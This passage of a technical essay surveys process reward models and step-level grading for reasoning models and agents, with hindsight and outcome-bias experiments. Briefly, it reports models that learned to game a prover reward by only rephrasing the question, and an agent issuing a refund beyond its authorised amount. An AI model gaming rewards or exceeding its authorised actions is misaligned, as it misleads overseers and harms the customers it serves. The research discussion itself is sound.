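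On GSM8K, with 20 candidates and the best setting for each model, accuracy was 69.6% with correctness labels, 71.3% with helpfulness labels and 69.0% with final results. Such similar scores are about what we should expect if nearly all correct steps are also helpful. We therefore can't tell from success on GSM8K whether a scoring model has learned to recognise correct steps or promising ones.

### Labels from sampled completions

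Human step labels are expensive, so many developers label steps automatically. They have a model finish the solution from a given step several times, which is the usual way to estimate value, and use the success rate as a label for the step's correctness. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that this confuses a PRM, which in their usage should judge whether the current step is correct, with a value model, which should predict whether the solution will succeed. Sampled completions provide training data for the value model.

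In their own experiments, a model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. On a hard problem, the model might succeed only 5% of the time even after a correct step. All eight attempts would then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the method would label a correct step as wrong about two times in three. On an easier problem, the model might make a mistake but correct it later in 30% of attempts. At least one of eight attempts would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, so the method would nearly always label the mistake as correct.

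More samples would give a better estimate of those success rates, but 5% still wouldn't be evidence of an error, nor 30% evidence of sound reasoning. Under this rule, more samples would even make a flawed step more likely to be judged sound, because each extra attempt is another chance to recover from the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from three sources. They used ProcessBench to test whether each PRM could find the first error in a solution, and they also tested whether it could pick a solution with the right answer from eight candidates. The ProcessBench F1 score is high only if a model both finds errors and accepts solutions that have none.

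| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding errors (F1) | Right answer, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three PRMs rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. I wouldn't make much of the reversal, since the last column spans only one percentage point and a plain majority vote scored 66.2%, better than all three. More importantly, a 16-point gap in finding errors made almost no difference to picking answers. The human labels came from different problems, so the fair comparison is between the top two rows, which used the same solutions. In those rows, judging the steps directly still beat sampling at finding errors.

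Best-of-eight selection scores a PRM on whether the solution it picks has the right answer, regardless of how the solution reached it. In ProcessBench, 259 solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, its hardest source, reach the right answer through faulty working. The PRM trained on human labels found the error in 28.2% of them, while a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier public set of labels from sampled completions, found it in 1.2%. Labels of this kind train a PRM to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, so it has little basis for flagging an error in one that does.

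Multiplying step scores gives a sensible score for the whole solution if each is the probability that one step is correct. But if each is the probability of eventual success, multiplying three scores of 0.8 counts much the same chance three times. Zhang and colleagues found that process reward models (PRMs) trained on sampled completions did better when they scored a solution by its last step alone, while the other PRMs did better with the product or minimum of the step scores.

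To fix this, the team kept a training solution only if the judge and the sampled completions agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team used the same filter for the larger Qwen PRM that did poorly on the olympiad proofs of *Hard2Verify*, so even much better correctness labels don't guarantee a reliable checker on hard material.

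### Progress for another solver

Setlur and colleagues, by contrast, want step rewards to raise the number of correct final answers. They point out that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution, so they reward a step for progress, meaning its advantage, rather than for correctness. They measure progress with a second model, called the prover, which tries to finish the solution from a given point and is unrelated to Lean.

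Write $\pi$ for the model in training and $\mu$ for the prover. The combined reward for a step is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the prover's advantage counts. The obvious choice would be to let the model be its own prover. That adds nothing, because its own advantage is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, and the combined reward becomes

$$(1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \alpha V^{\pi}(s).$$

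The last term is the same for every step the model could take from that point. Reinforcement learning shifts probability from worse steps to better ones, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so giving every step the same bonus or penalty has no effect on average. That leaves the ordinary outcome reward, multiplied by a constant.

This result is about the average update. A training run uses a limited number of samples, so a more precise estimate of the model's own advantages can still reduce the noise. At about the same time, Kazemnejad and colleagues obtained such estimates by running extra completions during training. Setlur and colleagues argue that a separate prover is more useful, because it can distinguish between steps that have similar advantages under the model itself.

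Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time after one step and 5% of the time after another, a difference of 15 points. Let the prover be the same model with four attempts and a perfect way of picking the best one. Its success rates are 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% and 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%, so the difference grows to 40 points. With 100 attempts it would succeed more than 99% of the time from either step, and the difference would nearly disappear. A very weak prover also shows little difference between steps, because it fails from all of them.

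The steps that are better for the prover must also be roughly the ones that are better for the model. If the prover were excellent at geometry and poor at algebra, and the model were the reverse, the prover would give different steps clearly different scores but reward the ones that the model can't follow up.

In the experiments, when a model with 2 billion parameters searched for solutions, a prover given four attempts worked better than one given two or 32. A 27-billion-parameter model gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one its own size. In reinforcement learning, adding the prover's advantages improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone. The team also tried rewarding each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, without subtracting the chance before it. Models trained this way ended up only rephrasing the question, which earned a high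 reward because a strong prover can solve a restated problem just as well as the original. PRM800K's labellers would probably have called those steps neutral.

Researchers have since applied the idea beyond reinforcement learning for mathematics, for example to web agents in AgentPRM. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), Zhang, Shang and colleagues returned to using a judge, but separated validity from progress. They gave GPT-5.6 a problem, the solution so far and one proposed step, and had it grade the step's validity, then its progress, on a scale from substantial to harmful. They used the clearest good and bad examples to find patterns in a model's internal activity associated with progress, and steered the model towards those patterns when its prediction of what to write next was uncertain.

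With this nudge, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 25 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, in at least one of four attempts, compared with 21 without it. The gain suggests that a judge can recognise some progress before knowing how the solution ends. However, some of the gain may come from avoiding invalid steps, because the bad examples included those as well as useless ones. Two reviewers both accepted 86.5% of a sample of 200 labels, but they were checking whether the judge's reasons were sound and supported the label, not whether the step went on to help.

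### One step and several questions

In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a player might open with 1 + 2 = 3. The arithmetic is correct, and the remaining numbers, 3, 3 and 4, can still make 24, since (3 + 3) × 4 = 24. A program can confirm this by trying every combination, so in such a small game even "the player can still win" is locally verifiable.

A player who always multiplies the two largest numbers wins from 1, 2, 3 and 4 by making 12, then 24, then multiplying by 1. After the opening move 1 + 2 = 3, the same player makes 12, then 36, and loses, so for this player the move has an advantage of −1, the worst possible. For a player who tries every combination, the move has an advantage of 0, because that player wins with or without it.

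The move was the same for each of those verdicts, and all of it was simple arithmetic. A grader can check that 1 + 2 is 3 without knowing who plays next, but has to know who plays next to judge how much the move helped. Whether a step can be judged on inspection therefore depends on what the grader is asking about it, and knowing that the task is mathematics isn't enough to tell.

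## Steps whose quality depends on later events

Two runs of the airline agent can be identical up to and including the cancellation, and yet only one of them leaves the customer without a flight. A grader who has read only that far can't tell whether cancelling had that result.

Properties like this are *consequence-dependent*. With $x$ for the prefix, $a$ for the step and $z$ for the continuation, as before, a property $P$ is consequence-dependent if the same prefix and step can get two verdicts:

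$$P(x,a,z) \neq P(x,a,z') \quad \text{for some possible } z, z'.$$

A continuation is possible if nothing in the prefix rules it out. The other flight may already be full when the agent cancels, but both endings are possible as long as the prefix doesn't show this.

A property that depends on later events is different from one that is merely hard to check. Waiting until the end of a run will show whether a customer got a flight, but it won't settle whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime.

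### Where the dependence comes from

Some steps help only if the right steps follow in the right order. In a classic puzzle from research on automated planning, block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them. The agent must build a tower with A on B and B on C, moving only one block at a time. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. The first move achieves neither half of the goal, and it is wasted if the agent then puts C back on A. Starting by putting B on C achieves half the goal, but the agent has to undo it because A is at the bottom of the pile. A grader who rewarded visible progress would prefer this move to the correct first move.

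Other steps are hard or impossible to undo. Suppose an agent is short of disk space and deletes a folder of old logs. The deletion does no harm if nobody needs the logs again, but it is a serious mistake if an auditor asks for them a month later. With a backup, the agent could restore the folder, and the deletion would do much less harm.

Steps that gather information, such as searches and tests, depend on what they find. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, describe a patient with a 5% chance of having a certain cancer. She and her physician have agreed to start treatment straight away only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect the cancer in 80% of people who have it, but would also give a false alarm in 20% of people who don't. If the X-ray is positive, the chance of cancer becomes

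$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 17\%.$$

That is still below 20%, so the physician shouldn't treat her whatever the X-ray shows, and the X-ray isn't worth doing. If the initial chance were 10%, a positive result would raise it to about 31%, so the X-ray could change the treatment, depending on the result.

The quality of a step can also depend on how other people respond to it. When an agent selling a used car asks for £9,000, the buyer may offer £8,500 or stop replying, and the response is partly an effect of the asking price. If the buyer stops replying, nobody learns what a lower price would have achieved. By contrast, an airline agent that cancels a booking and then finds the replacement flight full knows that searching first would have shown the same result, because the cancellation didn't change the number of seats available on that flight.

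The last source is the model's own ability. Suppose a coding agent finds a bug in the part of a program that handles dates and decides to rewrite that part from scratch. A capable agent may finish the job and remove several other bugs, while a weaker one may leave half the program using the old code and half using the new. The decision to rewrite was the same in both cases, and so was the way the environment behaved, but the later steps differed in quality. The policy $\pi$ in the value formula represents this difference.

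### The expected result of cancelling first

In the cancelled booking example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the new flight has a seat. A run scores 1 if the customer ends up on the new flight, 0.5 if they keep the old one, and −1 if they have no flight; searching does not affect the score. An agent that searches before cancelling will cancel only if it finds a seat.

| Order | Seat available (90%) | No seat (10%) | Expected score |
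|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel, then search | 1 | −1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 |
| Search, then cancel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 |

In nine runs out of ten, both orders end with the customer on the new flight and a score of 1. The *realised quality* of a step is the score its run gets, which is either 1 or −1 after an early cancellation. The step's *expected quality*, written $Q$ in the value formulas, is the average score over everything that could follow, weighted by probability. For the early cancellation, it is 0.8.

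Individual results are a poor guide to which order is better. If one customer's agent cancels first and another's, on an unrelated trip, searches first, the two runs tie in 81% of cases. The agent that searches first does better in 10%, and the agent that cancels first does better in the other 9%, when its customer's flight has a seat and the other customer's doesn't. A grader would need about 70 runs of each order for the expected gap of 0.15 to be twice its standard error.

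But the grader doesn't need to wait for any of these runs. She can calculate both expected scores from the chance of a seat, the three possible scores and what the agent will do next, all of which she could know before either agent acts. The claim "This step has an expected score of at least 0.9" gets the same verdict in every continuation, so by the definition it isn't consequence-dependent. If she can't judge it, it is because she lacks a model of the future, such as a good estimate of how often these flights have seats.

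She can rank the two orders with even less. If the chance of a seat is $p$, the gap between them is

$$0.5(1-p) - (-1)(1-p) = 1.5(1-p),$$

which is positive unless a seat is certain. As long as searching is free and the flight might be full, searching first is better, and the grader needs $p$ only to say by how much. The gap also comes entirely from the cancellation being final. If the airline let customers reinstate a cancelled booking within a day, the −1 would become 0.5 and the order wouldn't matter.

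The probability has to reflect what the agent could have known. An airline employee who can see the seat count would know whether the cancellation will end badly, and so would put the chance at 0 or 1. That estimate would be useful for stopping the agent, but unfair as a grade if the agent had no access to the count. If the agent could have checked and didn't, the grader can hold that against it.

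### Grading decisions by how they turned out

A grader who rated the cancellation 0.8 beforehand should still rate its expected quality 0.8 after learning that the customer was stranded, provided she trusted her estimate of the odds. People find this difficult. Baron and Hershey tested in five experiments whether people judge a decision by its outcome even when they know everything relevant that the decision maker knew.

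In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each student rated this decision twice, far apart in the list, once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died. The average rating was 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died.

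Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and lower in 9%. In the rest they gave the same rating, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The instructions had asked them to evaluate the quality of the thinking behind the decision. Seven of the eight students who were asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't count, but their ratings showed the same bias.

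The later experiments ruled out some other explanations:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | +0.70 on a scale from −3 to 3 |
| 2 | 41 | Participants also rated the arguments for and against | +3.5 to +5.0 on a scale from −30 to 30 |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, decided by a fair roulette wheel | +9.9 on the same scale |
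| 4 | 29 | The physician only advised, and the analysis used only people who said outcomes shouldn't count | +2.9 on the same scale |
| 5 | 111 | Each person saw only one outcome | More willing to let the decision maker choose for them |

A fair roulette wheel rules out inside knowledge, which participants might suspect a physician of having. One man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. Participants rated this choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200 instead, they still rated his choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

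In the fifth experiment, another student chose between two decks of cards, and a red card won $20 for both the student and the participant. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the make-up of the other. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after losing the first draw, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, while a red card is a reason to stay with it. But when the student had won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student had lost both, three became more willing and 12 less.

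Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. The gap between ratings after a success and after a death was larger than in the original. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90.

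Most of these participants thought outcomes should count, so many of them may have been following their own standard. Only 44 said outcomes shouldn't count, and they still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Neither study included people who weren't told the outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

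### A bad forecast can matter more than hindsight

Hiding the outcome from graders would remove outcome bias, but it wouldn't make them good at judging expected quality. Baron and Hershey's second experiment included an X-ray that couldn't change the treatment, so the right decision was to skip it.

| Decision | Rating if the patient had no cancer | Rating if she had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the X-ray, which was negative | 16.8 | 11.2 |
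| Skipped the X-ray | −1.0 | −9.3 |

The outcome changed these ratings by about 6 to 8 points, and the choice of test changed them by about 18 to 21, in favour of the wrong decision. The participants had all the numbers in the formula above, but most of them probably didn't do the calculation, and testing seems careful. A grader with the same intuition would approve an agent's pointless searches even without seeing how the run ended.

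A grader can also use outcomes as evidence without penalizing an agent for bad luck. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge may learn something from an outcome about what the decision maker knew. If an agent's transcript omits the page it was reading, a successful cancellation makes it a little more likely that the page showed a free seat. Outcomes also help the grader judge similar decisions later. If three of the next ten early cancellations leave customers stranded, she should start to doubt the figure of 90%. She can then give the next early cancellation a lower grade and explain that the old grade relied on a poor estimate.

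### Rules, forecasts and events

A grader may face three situations. In the first, a rule settles the question, as with the X-ray, where the agreed threshold and one line of arithmetic show that the test is useless. In the second, no rule settles it, but a competent judge can predict how well such a step usually turns out, as the physician can for the bypass operation from a death rate and an estimate of the benefit. In the third, no available judge can make a forecast worth relying on, so the grader has to wait for the outcome. The mystery deck is close to this, since nobody knows its make-up or can inspect it before drawing.

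The same step can raise all three types of question. A reviewer can apply a rule to check whether the airline agent got an explicit yes before it cancelled. Someone who knows how often flights fill up can predict how cancelling first tends to turn out. Nobody can know whether this customer will get a seat until the agent searches.

In a chess sacrifice, a player gives up a piece, hoping to gain something better. Chess writers distinguish real sacrifices from sham ones, in which the benefit is quick and forced. If every legal reply to a sham sacrifice leads to checkmate within three moves, a program can confirm this before the player makes the move, using only the rules of chess to list the replies.

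In a real sacrifice in chess, a player gives up material for a less definite advantage, such as an exposed enemy king. The rules determine the result of perfect play, but in most such positions nobody can calculate that far. A strong player can often judge whether the attack is worth the material, but is sometimes wrong. A beginner may have to watch the rest of the game, and even then may not know whether the sacrifice was sound or the opponent defended badly.

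### Move 37

A famous move in Go is harder to classify. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

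The commentators more or less had to wait for later events to judge Move 37, but AlphaGo already had a forecast when it played the move. Google DeepMind, which built the program, describes two neural networks, one that selects moves and one that predicts the winner. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo searched only the most promising lines of play and picked the move most likely to lead to a win. Neither the program nor the commentators could foresee the next hundred moves exactly, but AlphaGo had a better model of them. Move 37 therefore belongs with the steps whose quality a competent judge can predict if AlphaGo's network counts as an available judge, and with the steps that only later events can settle if the commentators are the only judges.

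The win is weaker evidence for the move than it seems from the story, because AlphaGo won four of the five games and might have won this one with an ordinary move. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early move in the fifth game that seemed wrong at the time but may have been a clever novelty. AlphaGo won that game too, but the win didn't establish whether the move was a mistake.

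Still, the commentators had a good reason to revise their opinion after the game. They couldn't see AlphaGo's calculations, so its results were indirect evidence of the information behind its moves. Baron and Hershey count this as one of the legitimate uses of an outcome. When a program keeps beating the best human players, its record is a reason to place some trust in a move they can't explain.

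The move's rarity is no reason to approve it, because most moves that a strong human would almost never play are probably bad. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google, and it led to his only win of the match, but we remember both moves because the players won.

### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues claim that agent actions have no clear-cut correctness. They give the example of a web-browsing agent that clicks the wrong button and lands on an unhelpful page. The agent can press the back button, so the click may not affect the final result.

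AgentPRM scores a step on two other qualities. *Promise* is their name for $Q$, and *progress* is their name for the advantage. They calculate progress by subtracting the promise of the previous step from the promise of the current one:

$$\text{progress}_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

They train one model to match estimates of both. To get the estimates, they have an agent attempt each task 16 times from the start, then work backwards from the final rewards, using the model's own predictions for the steps in between. Finishing the task many times from every intermediate step instead used 1.9 times as many tokens in their shopping task and 2.8 times as many in another.

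The AgentPRM paper tested its method in three simulated environments. In WebShop, an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. In BabyAI, it follows instructions in a grid of rooms, and in TextCraft, it makes items from Minecraft recipes. The paper also tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table gives the results for an agent with 3 billion parameters. At each step, the search kept the eight best partial attempts and tried eight next steps from each.

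| Task | Outcome reward model | Promise only | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (success rate) | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (reward) | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (success rate) | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| GSM8K | 72.9 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

The gains on WebShop and TextCraft are large. The others are small, and the agent test sets have only about 100 tasks each, so the BabyAI difference could easily be chance. With a smaller agent and a narrower search, the promise-only model did slightly better on BabyAI. That model also learned from cruder labels, which gave every step the final reward of its run, so the table doesn't show how much measuring progress helped. In a separate test that isolated this effect, removing the progress term from AgentPRM's training lowered its results.

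Xi and colleagues also used AgentPRM to train agents by reinforcement learning, and found that training was more stable and effective than with the other reward models. But the reward for each run was only AgentPRM's score for the final step. The experiment shows that AgentPRM is good at judging whole runs, but it doesn't test what happens when each step has its own reward.

### When the world adds luck

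The subtraction in the progress formula relies on each action having a fixed result. Nothing unexpected then happens between steps, so the promise of the last step equals the value just before the current one. The booking example shows what happens when an action's result can vary.

Suppose a scoring model estimates every probability exactly. The agent searches for a seat, a step with a promise of 0.95. The flight turns out to be full, so the agent keeps the old booking, a step with a promise of 0.5. The formula gives the second step a progress score of 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, although the agent had no better option.

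The true advantage is 0 because, once the search has returned, the value just before the step is already 0.5, assuming the agent always keeps the old booking when there is no seat. If the flight had been available, switching to it would have scored 1 − 0.95 = +0.05. Either way, the formula credits or penalises a sensible step for the search result.

Xi and colleagues' formal setup assumes that the environment always responds the same way to the same action, so the problem doesn't arise there. An agent that deals with customers or live seat counts can't rely on this assumption. A PRM for such an agent should estimate the value again after each response and subtract that estimate from the promise of the next step.

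### Agent steps that are plainly wrong

The back button example shows high *recoverability*, which means that the agent can easily correct a bad step later. A step can still be a mistake even if it is easy to correct. A model solving a maths problem can also write a false line, notice it and correct it, yet each line of algebra is still clearly correct or incorrect.

A wrong click in WebShop can be undone, but doing so uses one of the six rounds that Xi and colleagues allowed for each attempt. Suppose the shortest route to a purchase is to search, open the right product, choose a size and buy it. One wrong click and going back use two rounds, leaving just enough for those four steps. A second wrong click would make the task impossible. The same mistake can therefore be recoverable early in an attempt but not later, and a grader can tell which by counting the rounds in the prefix.

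Many wrong agent steps can be identified on inspection. If the instruction asks for a blue shirt and the agent buys one clearly labelled red, a grader can mark the purchase wrong without waiting for the final reward. In TextCraft, anyone with the recipe can see that an attempt to craft an item without the right ingredients will fail. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, a refund above the authorised amount was wrong as soon as the agent issued it.

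Xi and colleagues' argument is more convincing for choices that no instruction or rule settles, such as which of two plausible products to open first. Both clicks are allowed, and the better one is whichever is more likely to lead to a good purchase. Promise and progress are sensible scores for this kind of choice. Xi and colleagues are therefore right that correctness can't be the only standard for an agent, but they go too far in treating all agent steps as if they had no correct answer.

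A step that breaks a rule can also have high promise. Suppose 95% of customers who ask for a refund are eligible. An agent that never checks eligibility will still pay the right people 95% of the time, so a PRM trained on whether the right people got their money will learn to score the unchecked refund highly. A grader has to look in the transcript to find out whether the agent checked eligibility.

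## Judging the same step before and after its consequences are known

A grader makes a *prefix judgement* when she reads an agent's transcript only as far as the step she is grading, and a *hindsight judgement* when she also reads some or all of what came next. If she answers the same question about the same step both ways, any change in her grade comes from the continuation or from chance variation in her grading. Comparing the two grades therefore gives a rough idea of which steps she can grade on inspection.

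Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran it on decision models in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*. Decision models answer a question about a situation with a choice or a number instead of written text. Most of the paper's results are for JEV, a decision model from TypeSafe AI. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands such as "go to" and "take". Some tasks have steps that must be done in a fixed order. To put a heated mug in a cabinet, the agent has to heat the mug first, but it can put two pencils in a drawer in either order.

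JEV first scored an action from 0 to 1 for whether it helped, given the goal and everything up to and including the action, but not its result. It then scored the same action again with the immediate result included, and again with more and more of the remaining run. The team did this for all 2,849 actions in 167 successful runs, ranked the actions within each run by score, and counted how many places each one moved from its position in the ranking based on the first scores.

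Showing the immediate result moved an action by an average of 1.95 places in JEV's ranking, and showing the whole run moved it by 3.30. The runs averaged 17 actions, and shuffling 17 actions at random would move each one by an average of between five and six places. Hindsight therefore changed the ranking substantially, but less than a random shuffle would, and the immediate result alone produced more than half as much movement as the whole run.

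### The cold mug

One run illustrates these averages. The agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It found a mug, put it in the cabinet cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. The table gives JEV's scores for nine of the twelve actions.

| Step | Action | Prefix only | With immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Go to the coffee machine | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
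| 4 | Take the mug | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 6 | Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Take it out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 12 | Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The second look was pointless, because the agent had just looked and nothing had changed. The prefix was enough for JEV to judge this step, and its score stayed between 0.23 and 0.25 however much of the run JEV was given. In the same short household task, JEV credited opening the microwave only when given what followed, which raised that step's score from the lowest of the twelve to the fourth highest.

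The second look also fell from ninth place to last, although its score hardly changed, because other actions overtook it. A shift in rank therefore doesn't prove that the judge's assessment of that step changed. Some of the movement is also probably noise. JEV's score for heating the mug fell from 0.67 to 0.47 when JEV was given a little more of the run, in which nothing had gone wrong, and later rose to 0.70.

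Whether opening the microwave *contributed* is consequence-dependent, because the step would have achieved nothing if the agent had then walked away. But a person could have told that opening it was *sensible* without seeing the rest of the run, since the goal called for a heated mug and the agent was standing at a microwave with a cold one. The prefix is also enough to show that putting the mug away cold was premature. JEV's first scores of 0.20 and 0.79 were bad forecasts, and hindsight partly corrected them.

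Liu and colleagues found good evidence of why the forecasts were bad. They collected 116 situations in which an agent stood at the destination holding an object it still had to clean, heat or cool. When JEV chose the next action itself, it gave 14.6% of its probability to actions that led towards the missing state change and 63.8% to putting the object down. When they removed the placement from the goal, so that "put a heated mug on the side table" became "heat a mug", the share for the required actions rose to 77.6%. JEV could identify the required step, but it favoured an easier subgoal when the goal included one. A hint to consider dependencies between the requirements made little difference for any of the six models they tested.

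The correction was only partial. Even with the whole run visible, JEV gave 0.60 to putting the cold mug away, which the agent had to undo, but only 0.50 to going to the microwave, which the task required.

### Did it help, or will it succeed?

Every run in that comparison succeeded, and a judge that sees a successful run might score everything in it more highly because of the outcome. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed JEV another set of 462 whole runs and asked two different questions about each action.

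Their *Value* question is how likely the agent is to finish the task in its remaining steps if it takes this action and then carries on as usual. This is $Q$ from the value formulas, with a step limit. Their *Progress* question is whether the action contributed usefully toward the goal, with the caveat that useful steps can occur in runs that later fail and pointless detours in runs that succeed. Here a judge assesses progress directly, whereas AgentPRM computes it as the difference between two estimates of $Q$.

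| Type of action | Mean score, Value | Mean score, Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a subgoal | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| Anything else | 0.604 | 0.440 |
| Changes nothing and reveals nothing | 0.577 | 0.298 |

Within a single run, JEV scored the actions that completed a subgoal 0.36 higher than the useless ones when it answered the Progress question, but only 0.05 higher when it answered the Value question. Strictly, the Value question covers all the ways the run could have continued, even after the run has ended. But a judge that has seen the ending tends to base its answer on that ending, much like people with outcome bias, and every action in the run has the same ending, so the Value scores differ little.

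The other five models also separated the two types of action better with the Progress question, but the models were still not reliable judges. If a run had four actions that completed a subgoal, for example, the team checked how many of them were among the run's four highest-scored actions. By this measure, Decider v1.2, a decision model from Perplexity, missed 36.5% of the subgoal-completing actions across all runs, even when it could see the whole run.

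### Training another model on the scores

A hindsight score arrives too late to stop an action, but a developer can still use it for training. The team trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to do ALFWorld tasks, with JEV scoring its actions. They built on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each task several times, here eight, and learns from how each attempt compares with the rest of the group. In ordinary GRPO, every action in an attempt gets the same credit, $A^{\text{out}}$. The team added JEV's score $s$ for the action, relative to the average score $\bar{s}$ in the group:

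$$A = A^{\text{out}} + 0.5\,(s - \bar{s})$$

If the average is 0.5, opening the microwave (0.76) gains 0.13 and the second look (0.23) loses 0.135, although both steps were part of the same successful attempt.

The next table gives success rates for all four combinations of question and view. In the Pick and Look tasks the agent handles one object, and in Pick Two it places two objects in any order. In Clean, Heat and Cool it must change an object's state before putting it down.

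| Task type | GRPO alone | Prefix, Value | Prefix, Progress | Hindsight, Value | Hindsight, Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 85.3% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 84.8% | 90.5% |
| Look | 53.7% | 66.7% | 56.4% | 59.0% | 74.4% |
| Pick Two | 53.5% | 73.6% | 72.2% | 48.6% | 65.3% |
| Clean | 84.5% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 72.8% | 88.9% |
| Heat | 78.2% | 77.1% | 83.3% | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Cool | 59.7% | 66.7% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
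| All ALFWorld | 72.8% | 79.0% | 78.3% | 69.3% | 82.9% |
| WebShop | 56.8% | 67.7% | 66.6% | 68.3% | 71.4% |

Hindsight with the Progress question did best overall and on every type of task with a fixed order. On Pick and Pick Two, which have no fixed order, prefix scores with the Value question did better. This would make sense if hindsight mainly helps JEV judge steps whose usefulness becomes clear only later, since tasks without a fixed order have fewer such steps.

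This pattern comes from a small number of tasks, though. The percentages are consistent with a test of 140 tasks, 68 of which have a fixed order. On those 68, the model trained with hindsight and Progress completed 59 on average, and the next best completed about 54. On the other 72, the model trained on prefix scores with the Value question completed the most, about 60 compared with 57 for the next best, although hindsight did better on Look tasks. Each figure is an average over three tests of the same trained model, so the averages don't measure how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

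The gain over ordinary GRPO, from 72.8% to 82.9%, is less certain than the differences between the four kinds of score. Liu and colleagues took the GRPO figures from another team's earlier paper, so differences between the two set-ups could affect the comparison. They used that paper's task splits and most of its settings, which reduces the risk. The four kinds of score come from the same experiment, in which changing the question from Value to Progress, with the whole run visible, raised success by nearly 14 points on ALFWorld and 3 on WebShop.

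When JEV chose the actions itself, it completed 42.9% of the same ALFWorld tasks, and 14.7% of the tasks with a fixed order. Its hindsight scores still helped train a model that completed twice as many. JEV was evidently better at recognising a useful step afterwards than at choosing it in advance.

Both environments are text-only, with at most 30 actions in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. In software projects or office work, hundreds of actions may separate a step from its effects, and the paper leaves open whether a judge could still connect the two.

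Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used the same two environments but had no separate judge. After a run, they showed the model in training what each of its actions had led to, and measured how much this changed the probability it gave to the response it had written. With $h$ for the original context, $h^{+}$ for the context with the consequence added, and $y$ for a token (a word or part of a word) in the response, the change is

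$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid h^{+})}{\pi(y \mid h)}.$$

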